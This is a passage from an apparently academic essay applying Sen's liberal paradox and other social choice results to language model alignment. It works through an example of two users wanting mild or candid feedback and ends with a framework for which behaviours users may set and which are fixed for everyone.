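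Adding users does not lower the threshold. Suppose a large population has some people with Ann's tastes and the rest with Ben's, and each person puts a weight of 1 on their own answer and k on every other user's. If everyone chooses freely and k is below 1, there is no other list of answers that they all prefer, because people like Ann would gain only from a change that increased the total number of mild answers, and people like Ben only from one that reduced it. If k is above 1, a person like Ann and a person like Ben can exchange answers and both gain, while everyone else is indifferent because the totals stay the same. The freely chosen list then violates what Bachmann and colleagues call Pareto efficiency, which rules out an outcome if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, although the preference for the exchange isn't quite unanimous.

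If k is above 1, a user cares more about one stranger's answer than about their own, which seems unlikely for feedback on an essay but more plausible in politics. Ann and Ben might support rival parties, and each might enjoy answers that leave their own party's claims unchallenged but care even more that the model corrects the other side's claims. If each chose how the model answered them, it would challenge neither, although both would prefer a model that challenged them both.

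With dangerous information, Ann may care far more about strangers getting instructions for a bomb than about anything the model tells her. But a Sen conflict also requires Ben to care more about Ann getting the instructions than about getting them himself, and he almost certainly doesn't. They have an ordinary disagreement, in which Ben wants an answer and Ann wants nobody to have it. Sen's paradox requires a preference that both users share. There is none when one user wants free expression and another wants a safe environment, although Stanford's chapter describes such content moderation disputes as often involving "exactly this tension" from the paradox.

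### What the training data leave out

A developer could find out whether k is above 1 by asking people to compare lists. Ann, for example, would be asked whether she would rather get the mild answer while Ben gets the candid one, or the reverse. In standard annotation, people are asked only which of two answers is better. Ann picks mild whether she is thinking of herself, of Ben or of everyone, and Ben picks candid. The dataset contains one vote for each answer whether k is 3 or 1/3, so the developer cannot tell from it whether there is a conflict.

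*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) identifies a closely related gap that arises even when a developer wants to follow just one person. That person ultimately judges a whole decision rule, meaning what the system does on every input, but each comparison covers only one input. The paper calls a belief "inseparable" if the response it requires in one case depends on what the system does in others. For example, the belief that two users deserve equally frank answers is inseparable, so no comparison of two answers to a single prompt can express it.

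In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must affect all users. An annotator who marks the mild answer as better could be expressing either. If developers asked which, they would at least know whether shared answers or lists were the right alternatives for that prompt.

### What is left of the policy proposals

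Mishra's proposal for narrower models would partly change the alternatives. The paper gives the example of a student who uses a model in class and doesn't want to see language they consider racist. If everyone gets the same answer, this student's wish has to be weighed against everyone else's. If the model can answer each student differently, it can avoid that language for this student without changing what anyone else reads. Sen's theorem is then an obstacle only if all the students would prefer some other arrangement.

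Still, the theorem gives little support to building a model for each group. It needs only two people, so it applies within a group that shares a model just as it does to the whole population. People can also still have nosy preferences about other groups' models. If Ann and Ben each have their own model and k is 3, both would still rather swap. The theorem also doesn't imply that every user will be misaligned in some dimension. It shows that some possible set of preferences leads to a conflict, but there could still be a population in which everyone gets what they want.

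A better argument for narrower models uses no theorem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the case of annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. A model trained on their pooled judgements will tend towards directness and suit the 40% badly, and someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Giving the same answer to people who disagree causes this problem even if nobody cares what anyone else reads.

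The 30/45/25 example is enough to support the disclosure proposal without Sen's theorem. But the theorem suggests that a model card that names the voting rule should also list the matters the developer leaves to each user, since no voting rule for shared answers describes those.

### Earlier doubts about social choice and AI

Others connected these theorems with AI before Mishra. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), accepted in 2017, argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to follow. Before counting any votes, designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a more hopeful proposal that Prasad made in 2018. Prasad thought that disagreement about ethics made social choice necessary, and imagined AI with tiers of authority.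 People could delegate the rules for low-level goals, but the higher-level rules, a kind of constitution, would need stronger endorsement, such as a vote.

Gabriel doubted, because of the impossibility theorems, that aggregation could settle the deeper questions, and pointed out that a vote on the constitution might run into the same paradoxes. He did not think this made democratic design hopeless. Dai and Fleisig similarly warn against the "naive interpretation" that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable, because the desirable conditions vary with the decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) adds that social choice theory not only uncovers irrational collective choices but also supplies tools for preventing them.

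These writers mostly had Arrow's theorem in mind. Several of the objections to applying it to AI are much weaker for Sen's theorem, and one is stronger.

### Objection: the theorems cover every possible profile

Both theorems assume an unrestricted domain, but a developer faces one population, whose preferences might never take a form that causes a conflict. In the repaired example about party X, we can count how many profiles do. Two annotators who each rank three outputs without ties can produce 36 profiles, and only two of these give a cycle. One is the profile in the example, and the other is its mirror image, in which A ranks the outputs 2, 1, 3 and B ranks them 3, 2, 1. For the conflict to remain when more annotators are added, each must share the first two annotators' preference between outputs 1 and 2, as half of all rankings do. With ten annotators and random rankings, the conflict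 would occur in about one profile in 4,600. Real rankings aren't random, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that Sen's conflict becomes rarer as the group grows.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a majority cycle (a Condorcet cycle) approaches one exponentially as the number of responses increases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mistakenly describes this as a result about a growing number of annotators. A simple calculation shows why the result is plausible. If each separate group of three responses had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, 300 responses would contain 100 such groups and have a 63% chance of at least one cycle. With 1,500 responses, the chance would exceed 99%.

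A language model can produce far more answers than that, so the objection is a weak defence of the idea that one score can represent majority preferences. Cycles may still matter little in practice, because a cycle among three poor answers is harmless if a majority prefers some fourth answer to each of them.

Dai and Fleisig represent each answer, together with its prompt, as a point in a space of features and assume that a person's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. This assumption restricts people's preferences only weakly. If three answers do not lie on a single line in that space, each of their six possible rankings results from some set of weights, so the profile with the cycle can still occur.

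*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules that computers learn from data, argues that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic, because a rule's failures may be rare or common depending on how preferences are distributed. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often a system violates a condition on a sample of inputs and preferences. For Sen's conflict, an auditor could ask a sample of users about lists and count how often everyone surveyed rejects the outcome of their own free choices. Under the theorem, no design can guarantee a rate of zero while also protecting those choices, but the actual rate has to be measured.

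### Objection: the theorems use only rankings

A ranking cannot show that Ann cares slightly about the tone of her feedback and Ben cares enormously. This is a serious limit on Arrow's theorem, which no longer applies if people grade alternatives on a scale that means the same thing to everyone. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, was optimistic for this reason. He attributed Arrow's result to two constraints that may not hold for AI systems. The first is that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. The second, which is not one of Arrow's conditions, is that people need an incentive to report their preferences honestly.

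Better information doesn't remove Sen's conflict. The values in the table for k = 3 are exact, and the swap gives each person 3 instead of 1. The cycle still occurs because minimal liberalism requires the rule to follow Ann's preference about her own answer, no matter what Ben prefers or how strongly. Knowing how strong the preferences are may help a developer decide which condition to give up.

In any case, RLHF as usually practised has little information about strength, because a reward model's scores come from counting which answers people preferred.

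### Objection: training uses probabilities

Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to language models, since Arrow dealt with rankings of discrete alternatives while RLHF optimises continuous rewards and combines preferences probabilistically. Gârbacea still applies Arrow's insight that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values. This position is reasonable, but Arrow's proof is not the best evidence for it, or for Mishra's claim about voting rules.

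The concession may also be too generous. A reward model's scores still rank the answers, as they did in the 30/45/25 example. Even methods without a separate reward model can be studied as voting rules. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons.

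Using probabilities does not resolve a cycle either. Suppose "x ranks above y" means that the policy gives x more often than y. In the repaired example, output 3 would have to be more probable than output 1, output 1 more probable than output 2, and output 2 more probable than output 3, which is impossible. On Mishra's stricter reading, in which a losing output is forbidden, each demand forbids one of the three outputs, so any answer the policy gives violates a demand.

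Randomising can only spread the violations across the demands. Eckersley calculated a lower bound on them for a system that is uncertain about the correct ranking and assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. His examples came from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, but the result applies to any cycle of demands. Any ranking without cycles must break at least one demand in the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each demand add up to at least one. With n demands, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. This bound is a third for the party example and for Ann and Ben at k = 3, and a quarter for the general four-alternative version of Sen's proof.

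Eckersley also considered a system that may leave some comparisons open. If the ranking must be transitive, at least two must stay open, because the remaining demands in the cycle would settle a single open comparison in the wrong direction. Sen's theorem requires only that the ranking have no cycles, and under that weaker condition one open comparison is enough. Eckersley thought such uncertainty was desirable in systems that make high-stakes decisions. He suggested, for example, that a system choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human supervisor.

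## Choosing which of Sen's conditions to give up

At k = 3, Ann (who wants mild feedback) and Ben (who wants candid feedback) each get 1 if they choose for themselves and 3 if they swap. Both therefore prefer to swap, which conflicts with protecting their individual choices. Most replies to Sen keep the ban on cycles and either give up one of his other conditions or redefine rights.

### Ruling out nosy preferences

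The conflict arises only when people care a great deal about each other's affairs, so the simplest reply is to assume that they don't. Mori's *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) lists work by Peter Hammond from 1982 and several later papers that restrict the profiles a rule must handle. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) traces one such restriction, "self-supporting preferences", back to 1981.

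The case of Ann and Ben at k = 1/3 shows how a restriction can work. Ann then ranks both lists in which she gets mild feedback above both lists in which she doesn't, and Ben does the same with candid feedback. Suppose everyone judges lists this way, looking first at their own answer and using other people's answers only to break ties. Sen's conflict is then impossible for the same reason as when people care only about their own answers. If everyone prefers one list to another, nobody's own answer is worse in the preferred list.

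How often real groups meet such a condition is an open question. Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, found through numerical computations that adding people, or adding pairs that people decide, made the conflict more likely. They had thought it reasonable to expect the conflict to become rarer as a group grows. In the example about party X, each new annotator did make the conflict rarer, because the new annotators had no rights and any one of them could break the unanimity.

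The result changes if every newcomer also has rights. Suppose each person decides which of two answers they get, and everyone ranks the complete lists of everyone's answers at random. With two people, there is a one in eight chance that every list is ruled out by someone's right to choose another, even without the unanimity condition. With many people, the chance is about 37%. Real preferences are far less random, and most users probably have no opinion about a stranger's answers, but a larger population does not by itself prevent this problem.

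A restriction on preferences also gives no guidance when people violate it, as Ann and Ben do at k = 3. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) argues that relying on such a restriction is especially hard for followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them. On that view, Ben isn't free if he controls his own feedback only because Ann happens not to mind.

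Sen hoped for "values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices" (quoted by Schwartz in *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*). A society with such values would rarely face the paradox, but the designer of a rule has to work with the preferences people already have.

### Discounting nosy preferences

We could also accept that nosy preferences exist but give them no weight. In *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, Tuzet defends a redefined Pareto efficiency that separates internal preferences, about a person's own life, from external ones. He builds on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. If we delete the nosy part of Ann's and Ben's preferences, free choice is still worth 1 to each of them but the swap is worth 0. Unanimity then favours free choice,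 so the conflict disappears.

The usual argument for discounting nosy preferences, which Mori attributes to Paul Milgrom and Ronald Dworkin, is that they lead to double counting. If Ann cares about what Ben gets, a calculation that includes both her view and his counts Ben's feedback twice. This argument applies if Ann wants Ben to have whatever he likes. At k = 3, though, Ann wants the opposite of what Ben wants, and her view would outvote his by 3 to 1 on his own feedback, which seems a stronger reason to leave her view out.

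However, the same filter also removes preferences that most people would want to count, such as the wish that strangers not learn to build bombs. A selective filter could keep those, but it needs a definition of harm, and Prude would say that Lewd's reading does harm. Discounting therefore moves the disagreement to what counts as harm. This hardly matters for feedback on an essay, since it's difficult to see how Ben's candid feedback could harm Ann.

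Julian Blau (1975) instead let nosy preferences affect people's rights. He called people meddlesome if they care more about someone else's choice than about their own, as measured by the gaps in their rankings. Ann is meddlesome at k = 3 because she ranks another list between mild–mild and mild–candid, which differ only in Ben's feedback, but none between mild–mild and candid–mild, which differ only in her own. Ben is meddlesome too. If both therefore lose their rights, the rule may choose the swap, but it may also give them both mild feedback or both candid feedback, because unanimity rules out only the outcome of free choice.

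It also seems wrong for Ben to lose control of his own feedback because he has strong opinions about Ann's. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Blau's proposal nor a related one by Gibbard completely satisfactory. It proposes several weaker notions of a right, but concedes that the reader must decide "which deficiencies are the least incapacitating".

### Questioning unanimity

Sen himself chose to allow exceptions to unanimity. The principle seems undeniable when people agree about something that concerns them all, but Prude and Lewd agree only in that they rank two outcomes the same way. Each has a view about the other's reading, and neither wants to follow the other's view about his own. In *Rights: Formulation and Consequences* (1996), his rejoinder to a symposium on the paradox, Sen wrote that thinking about the paradox can change how we interpret both "preference"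 and "unanimity".

Ann might rank the swap above free choice because she wishes for it, or because she judges that it ought to happen. She could want Ben to get gentler feedback and still think it's none of her business to arrange it. In that case, a rule that counts her wish as a vote for the swap would misrepresent her.

Suzumura turned this thought into a formal condition. A "liberal individual" asks that their preferences count only where they are compatible with other people's preferences about those people's own personal spheres. Suppose Ann is such a person and k is 3. Ben's preference about his own feedback forms a cycle with two of Ann's preferences, the one about her own feedback and the one for the swap, so she must withdraw one of them. If she withdraws her preference for the swap, she keeps control of her own feedback, the swap no longer has unanimous support, and free choice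 stands. Ben doesn't have to be liberal too, because one liberal individual is enough to prevent the conflict in a group of any size.

The best objection is that Ann and Ben each end up with 1 when they could have had 3, and no third person benefits from the refusal. If both say, after reflection, that they want the swap and want this preference to count, overruling them in the name of liberalism is rather odd. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) reviews two rounds of debate, in 1971 and 1996, and finds that both led to the verdict that Sen's liberalism is itself "illiberal".

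This objection is strong if Ann and Ben have asked for the swap. It is much weaker if somebody has only inferred from their rankings that they would like to swap, because a person's ranking doesn't show whether they want it to govern someone else's life.

### Waiving and trading rights

If the swap makes both people better off, they could agree to it. Gibbard built this idea into a rule in 1974. Karni describes the rights in Gibbard's system as alienable, meaning their holders can give them up, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*.

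Under Gibbard's rule, a person's right to x over y lapses if choosing x would allow other people's rights, or a unanimous preference, to lead from x to something that the person likes no better than y. At k = 3, Ann could use her right to replace the swap, candid–mild, with mild–mild, which would raise her total from 3 to 4. But Ben would then use his own right and choose candid feedback, leaving her with 1. This is less than the 3 she started with, so her right lapses. Ben's right to replace candid–mild with candid–candid lapses for the same reason, because Ann would respond by choosing mild feedback. No remaining right ranks anything above the swap, so Gibbard's rule can choose it.

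The weakness of this solution is that nobody has agreed to anything. If Ann would do better by giving up her right, the rule treats her as if she had given it up. She may prefer to keep her say even if that leaves her worse off by 2. The rule also requires reliable information about people's nosy preferences, which they might misreport if it helped them.

Actual agreements avoid the first problem. The economist James Buchanan and others argued that people who hold rights can trade them, and Schwartz applies this idea to the book. If Lewd owns the only copy, Prude can buy it at a high price and lock it away. Both are better off after the sale, so Schwartz thinks assigning ownership is enough to resolve the paradox.

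However, Schwartz's solution depends on adding money to the alternatives. Nobody ends up reading the book. That was Lewd's last choice among the original three outcomes, and he accepts it only because he is paid. Whether a sale takes place depends on how much money Prude has as well as on how much he minds. Ownership alone also doesn't help Ann and Ben, since each already controls their own feedback. They could reach the swap only with a contract about what each will read.

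Sen objected to such contracts because of how they would have to be enforced. After the swap, Ann can raise her total from 3 to 4 by going back to mild feedback, which would reduce Ben's to 0. Ben has the same incentive, and if both go back, each ends up with 1 again. Someone would therefore have to check that each keeps reading feedback they dislike, just as someone would have to check that Prude was reading the novel and not just turning the pages. Such checks would intrude on private life more than the interference the rights were meant to prevent. Sen also doubted that people with nosy preferences would always want to bargain over them, since someone may dislike what a neighbour reads and still think it wrong to buy the neighbour's compliance.

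Enforcement is easier for a language model in one respect, because the provider controls which answers it sends. But the provider would have to refuse Ann when she changed her mind and asked for mild feedback, and she could get it from another model.

Dennis Mueller asks where the rights come from. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), he supposes that everyone has already agreed on them in a constitution. A similar paradox can still occur, but if the drafters chose well which actions to protect, it will be unlikely and the welfare losses will be small.

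The example supports this. When Ann and Ben have the same k, each loses k − 1 by choosing freely instead of swapping, a loss of 2 at k = 3 but 0.1 at k = 1.1. Suppose one user in ten has a k of 3 and everyone else's is below 1. Only one random pair in a hundred would then want to swap, so the average loss over all users is 0.02, while free choice gives each user an answer worth 1. For most everyday matters, then, it is probably better to protect the choice and accept occasional inefficiency than to build a system for waiving rights.

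### Rights as permitted moves

All of these replies accept Sen's view of a right as a power over the collective ranking. Robert Nozick rejected that view in 1974, holding that people use their rights to fix certain features of the world, such as what they read, and that any collective choice takes place among the remaining possibilities. Peter Gärdenfors and others later formalized the idea, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) expressed it through game forms. A game form specifies which actions each person may take and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, without including any preferences or ranking.

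Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell an example by Gaertner and his co-authors to show how the two views differ. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each decides which to wear. Their rankings are as follows, with person 1's shirt listed first in each pair.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
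| Person 1 | white, white | blue, blue | white, blue | blue, white |
| Person 2 | white, blue | blue, white | white, white | blue, blue |

Neither knows anything about the other's preferences, so suppose each plays safe and picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. Both then wear white. Person 2 would have preferred to wear blue next to person 1's white, so on Sen's view the outcome violates person 2's right, if the right covers that pair of outcomes. Yet nobody interfered with person 2's choice of shirt. If both people instead pick the shirt whose best possible result is better, person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue. The outcome changes even though no preference has changed, so no rule that maps preferences to outcomes can describe what happens when people are left to choose.

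The example relies on people not knowing what others will do, as is usual in private life. It is a persuasive account of what it means to choose one's own shirt. Game forms also remove Gibbard's conflict between the conformist and the non-conformist, because each has the right only to choose a colour, not to a particular combination of colours.

Game forms can't easily represent rights that depend on other people's motives. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employee's freedom of religion. An employer may dismiss the employee for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. A game form that lists dismissal as either permitted or forbidden can't express this, and Pattanaik and Xu think the problem affects practically every right to do something. Sen objected that the approach doesn't allow a small violation of one right to prevent a large violation of another. *Rights: Why do they matter,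 and to whom?* answers that there are good reasons to refuse such trade-offs if rights matter because people would agree to them in a social contract.

The inefficiency remains, though. If Ann and Ben may each choose their own feedback, they end up with mild–candid at k = 3, although both would prefer the swap. This violates unanimity, but there is no logical contradiction, because a game form doesn't have to rank mild–candid above anything.

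The conflict can also return when people choose the game form itself. Suppose Ann and Ben vote on whether each should set their own feedback or the provider should assign the swap. At k = 3, both vote for the provider to assign it. Whoever sets up the system must then decide whether to respect that vote or keep the individual choices it would abolish.

Individual choice gives people no reason to lie, a practical advantage that these arguments leave out. Suppose a rule asks for everyone's utilities and picks the list with the highest total. If Ann and Ben are honest at k = 3, the rule picks the swap. But if Ann claims to value her own mild feedback at 4 instead of 1, mild–mild has the highest reported total, and Ann's true utility rises from 3 to 4. If Ben also exaggerates in the same way, the rule picks mild–candid, the same result as free choice, and each gets a true utility of 1.

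In 1999, Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen (not Amartya Sen) proved a general result about strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. As Mori summarises it, when outcomes are lists with one entry per person, a rule is strategyproof if and only if each person decides their own entry. The result must have further conditions, since a rule that ignores all reports is also strategyproof. Still, it is a good argument for free choice in any system that can learn about preferences only by asking.

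### Individual sovereignty and self-regarding utility

Sen's minimal liberalism protects one pair of alternatives for each of two people. Mori asks what follows if society respects all such choices for everybody, including choices that involve risk. An outcome is again a list with one entry per person, and every combination of entries is possible. Each person ranks lotteries over lists by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and so does society. Mori then makes two assumptions:

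- Mutual independence: a person is indifferent between two lotteries if both give the same probabilities for that person's own entry and the same joint probabilities for everyone else's.
- Individual sovereignty: if two lotteries give the same joint probabilities for everyone except one person, society ranks them as that person does.

Mutual independence allows people to care about others as much as they like. It requires only that the two concerns add up, so that person i's utility for a list x has the form

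uᵢ(x) = sᵢ(xᵢ) + oᵢ(x₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is the self-regarding part, which depends on i's own entry, and oᵢ is the other-regarding part, which depends on everyone else's. Ann's and Ben's utilities have this form. The theorem is that, under mutual independence, society respects individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is

u₀(x) = b₁s₁(x₁) + … + bₙsₙ(xₙ), with every weight bᵢ positive.

The other-regarding parts have vanished, even from decisions that affect many people at once.

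Ann and Ben show why. Compare a coin toss between mild–mild and candid–candid with a coin toss between mild–candid and candid–mild. Both give Ann an even chance of each kind of feedback, and the same is true for Ben. At k = 3, Ann values both tosses at 2, so she is indifferent. Because Ben's chances are the same in both, sovereignty requires society to share her indifference:

u₀(mild–mild) + u₀(candid–candid) = u₀(mild–candid) + u₀(candid–mild).

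Rearranging gives

u₀(mild–mild) − u₀(candid–mild) = u₀(mild–candid) − u₀(candid–candid).

Each side is the value to society of changing Ann's feedback from candid to mild, with Ben's fixed at mild on the left and at candid on the right. The two sides are equal, so this value doesn't depend on what Ben gets. It is positive because Ann prefers mild feedback and sovereignty requires society to follow her preference. By the same argument, changing Ben's feedback from mild to candid has a positive value. Free choice includes both improvements and the swap includes neither, so society must rank free choice first and the swap last, however it weights the two people.

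Unanimity leads to the opposite conclusion. Building on work by John Harsanyi in 1955, economists have proved that if society uses expected utility and respects every unanimous preference over lotteries, its utility must be a weighted sum of people's full utilities, nosy parts included. (The result uses strong Pareto, under which society also prefers x to y if some people prefer it and the rest are indifferent.) With equal weights and k = 3, the two methods give these totals:

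| Ann gets | Ben gets | Sum of full utilities | Sum of self-regarding utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 4 | 1 |
| mild | candid | 2 | 2 |
| candid | mild | 6 | 0 |
| candid | candid | 4 | 1 |

Summing full utilities gives the swap 6 and free choice 2, while summing self-regarding utilities gives the swap 0 and free choice 2. The two sums rank the lists in opposite orders. In general, the full sum equals 2k minus (k − 1) times the self-regarding sum, so the orders are opposite when k is above 1 and identical when it is below 1.

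### How strangers' views come to dominate

Eden and Piacquadio (2025) prove in *The Ethical Mirror* that if a society keeps unanimity, its preferences must closely mirror people's ethical views. If people dislike income inequality among strangers, for example, this tightly limits how much inequality society may accept. If people are paternalistic about others' choices, society must be paternalistic too. Mori describes the two results as complementary, since a society that respects unanimity largely ignores self-regarding preferences, while one that respects sovereignty largely ignores other preferences.

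This is partly because each person has only one self-regarding view of their own answer, while everybody else may have an other-regarding view of it, and in a large population those views can add up to much more. Suppose there are 10,000 users, of whom 4,000 have Ann's taste for mild feedback and 6,000 have Ben's taste for candid feedback. Each values their own answer at 1 and every other person's answer at k = 0.001. Ann's own preference adds 1 to the case for giving her mild feedback, and the other 3,999 people with her tastes add 3.999. The 6,000 people with Ben's tastes add 6 to the case for giving her candid feedback, so the sum of full utilities is higher if she gets that. The same calculation applies to every other user who wants mild feedback, so all 4,000 lose the answer they want even though nobody cares much about anyone else's answer.

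Eden and Piacquadio suggest that their result provides a new rationale for paternalism, but it does so only for someone who is more confident in unanimity than in individual choice. Others can take the result as a reason to doubt that unanimity should cover nosy preferences. The case of the 10,000 users makes this second reading more attractive for personal matters such as tone. Sovereignty also excludes other-regarding views about fairness or danger, and the second reading is less attractive for those.

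Mori leaves one role for other-regarding preferences, which is to set the weights. In a group of at least three people, suppose that everyone cares to some degree about everyone else and accepts each person's own view of what is good for them. Three conditions then determine the weights:

- If everyone has the same preferences, society adopts them.
- It doesn't matter who holds which preferences.
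- When only some people's outcomes are at stake, society considers only preferences about those people.

The weight on each person must then be the geometric mean of the weights that all group members give that person. Ann and Ben don't qualify, because each wants the other to have the feedback that the other dislikes.

Even when people are this considerate, the social choice can violate unanimity. Suppose Cara gives equal weight to herself, Dev and Eli. Dev and Eli do the same, except that they give each other a weight of 1/8. The geometric mean of the weights each person receives is then 1 for Cara and 1/2 each for Dev and Eli. Suppose a change lowers Cara's own utility by 1.05 and raises Dev's and Eli's by 1 each. All three want the change, because Cara's full utility rises by 0.95 and Dev's and Eli's by 0.075 each. But society's utility falls by 0.05, so society rejects it. Mori also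 warns that weights of this kind reflect people's prejudices and favour people with many friends or a large family.

### When people disagree about the facts

Unanimity is harder to defend if Ann and Ben differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. Suppose they already have the swap, worth 3 to each, and somebody proposes an update to the model that will make all feedback either mild or candid. Ann is 90% sure that it will be mild, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be candid. Each would get 4 if right and 0 if wrong, so each expects 3.6 and both support the update. But the update is a good bet for Ann only if the chance of mild feedback is above 75%, and for Ben only if it is below 25%. No probability meets both conditions, so they agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the update.

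Economists have known since the late 1970s that respecting such agreements can force a planner to ignore people. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that the problem persists even if people are unsure of their probabilities and the planner need not rank every pair of plans. In this model, each person i assigns a number cᵢ(p) ≥ 0 to every probability distribution p. The number is 0 for the distributions that i finds most plausible and higher for the others. Person i weakly prefers plan f to plan g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus cᵢ(p) is at least the expected utility of g. Distributions that i finds implausible therefore rarely prevent i from preferring one plan to another.

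Nakamura also assumes that, for each person, some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone. If the planner then respects every unanimous preference, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities with weights αᵢ ≥ 0, and the planner's c₀(p) must be at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p. The planner must find some distribution p most plausible, which means c₀(p) = 0, so everyone with a positive weight must also have cᵢ(p) = 0 at that p. If no distribution is most plausible for everybody, at least one person's weight must therefore be zero. For example, if Ann's single most plausible chance is 60% and Ben's is 61%, the planner must give at least one of them zero weight.

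Unanimity is therefore a demanding condition even without nosy preferences, which gives some independent support to Sen's view that not every shared preference should count.

Disagreement about facts also causes trouble for sovereignty. Mori gives an example with three possible states of the world. Ann assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while Ben assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The table lists who gets the answer they want under each of two plans.

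| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan f | Ann and Ben | Ann | neither |
| Plan g | neither | Ben | Ann and Ben |

Ann believes that f gives her a 3/4 chance of the answer she wants and g gives her 1/4, while Ben's chance is 1/2 either way. She concludes that the choice affects only her chance, so society should follow her preference and choose f. Ben believes that his chance is 1/4 under f and 3/4 under g, while Ann's is 1/2 either way, so he concludes that society should follow his preference and choose g. Mori avoids the contradiction by applying sovereignty only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's utility is then still a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities.

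Mori's result also depends on which lists are possible. It holds if we can get from any possible list to any other by changing one person's entry at a time, as we can with Ann's and Ben's four lists. It fails if three people must occupy three houses, because nobody can move unless someone else moves too, and sovereignty then places no limits on society's preferences. One spare house is enough to restore the result. The same problem arises if Ann and Ben must get the same feedback, because the only possible lists are then mild–mild and candid–candid, which differ for both of them. Sovereignty therefore protects Ann and Ben only if the model can give them different answers.

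## Deciding what each user may set and what is fixed for everyone

A model can usually give Ann mild feedback and Ben candid feedback, but it shouldn't give Ben Ann's medical records, even if he wants them. Respecting personal spheres therefore requires someone to decide where each person's sphere ends. For language models, developers mostly decide this, in advance and for people they don't know.

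### Serving the user and serving society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate two goals that people often confuse when discussing AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them.

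In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The software and its effects may be identical in both cases. Better instructions would help in the first case, but only outside rules would restrain Mark in the second.

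Korinek and Balwit define a system's operator as whoever creates, runs and controls it, and note that these can be different parties. With a language model, one company may train the model, a tutoring business may build an app on it, and a student may use the app. If the student wants a finished essay and the business wants her to write her own, the model can't be directly aligned with both.

Externalities alone are too broad a guide to where a personal sphere ends. Lewd's reading could count as an externality because it makes Prude unhappy without Prude's agreement. Korinek and Balwit narrow the task by asking AI systems to follow only comparisons that society broadly agrees on, leaving the rest open. People may also agree to leave a matter to individual choice, and they often record such agreements as rights.

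This is a sensible response to Arrow's theorem, but it has two problems. First, Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal as well as unanimous agreement, and near-universal preferences, unlike unanimous ones, can form a cycle. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten answers in the same circular order, but each group starts one answer later than the group before. Then 90% of people rank answer 1 above answer 2, 90% rank 2 above 3, and so on, until 90% rank 10 above 1. Second, Sen's problem remains. If Ann and Ben both prefer to swap feedback but also agree that feedback is a private matter, the two agreements conflict, and the definition of social alignment doesn't settle which should take priority.

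### Four reasons to object to someone else's answer

A developer can make more progress by asking why people object to what the model tells others. Most objections are of four types, and different types support different kinds of rules.

| Ground for objecting | Who bears the cost | Who could waive the objection | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | people outside the conversation | in practice, nobody | fixed if the harm is severe |
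| Exposure of private data | the person the data describe | that person | fixed unless that person agrees |
| Paternalism | the user | the user, if an adult | a default that the user can change |
| Mere disapproval | the objector, through distaste | no waiver needed | the user's choice |

Harm to third parties is the strongest ground for a fixed rule, because a user can't consent for somebody else. The rule often has to cover harmless users too. Suppose one in a million people who ask for a bomb recipe would use it to kill ten people and couldn't find it elsewhere. Each answer would then cause 0.00001 deaths on average, and ten million answers would cause about 100. If the developer can't tell which users are dangerous, it has to refuse everyone.

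Most harms are smaller than this, and Korinek and Balwit don't think society should reduce externalities to zero. A system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. They also count echo chambers as an externality. It takes many answers to create one, so banning particular answers is a poor remedy, and changing a default for everyone would probably work better.

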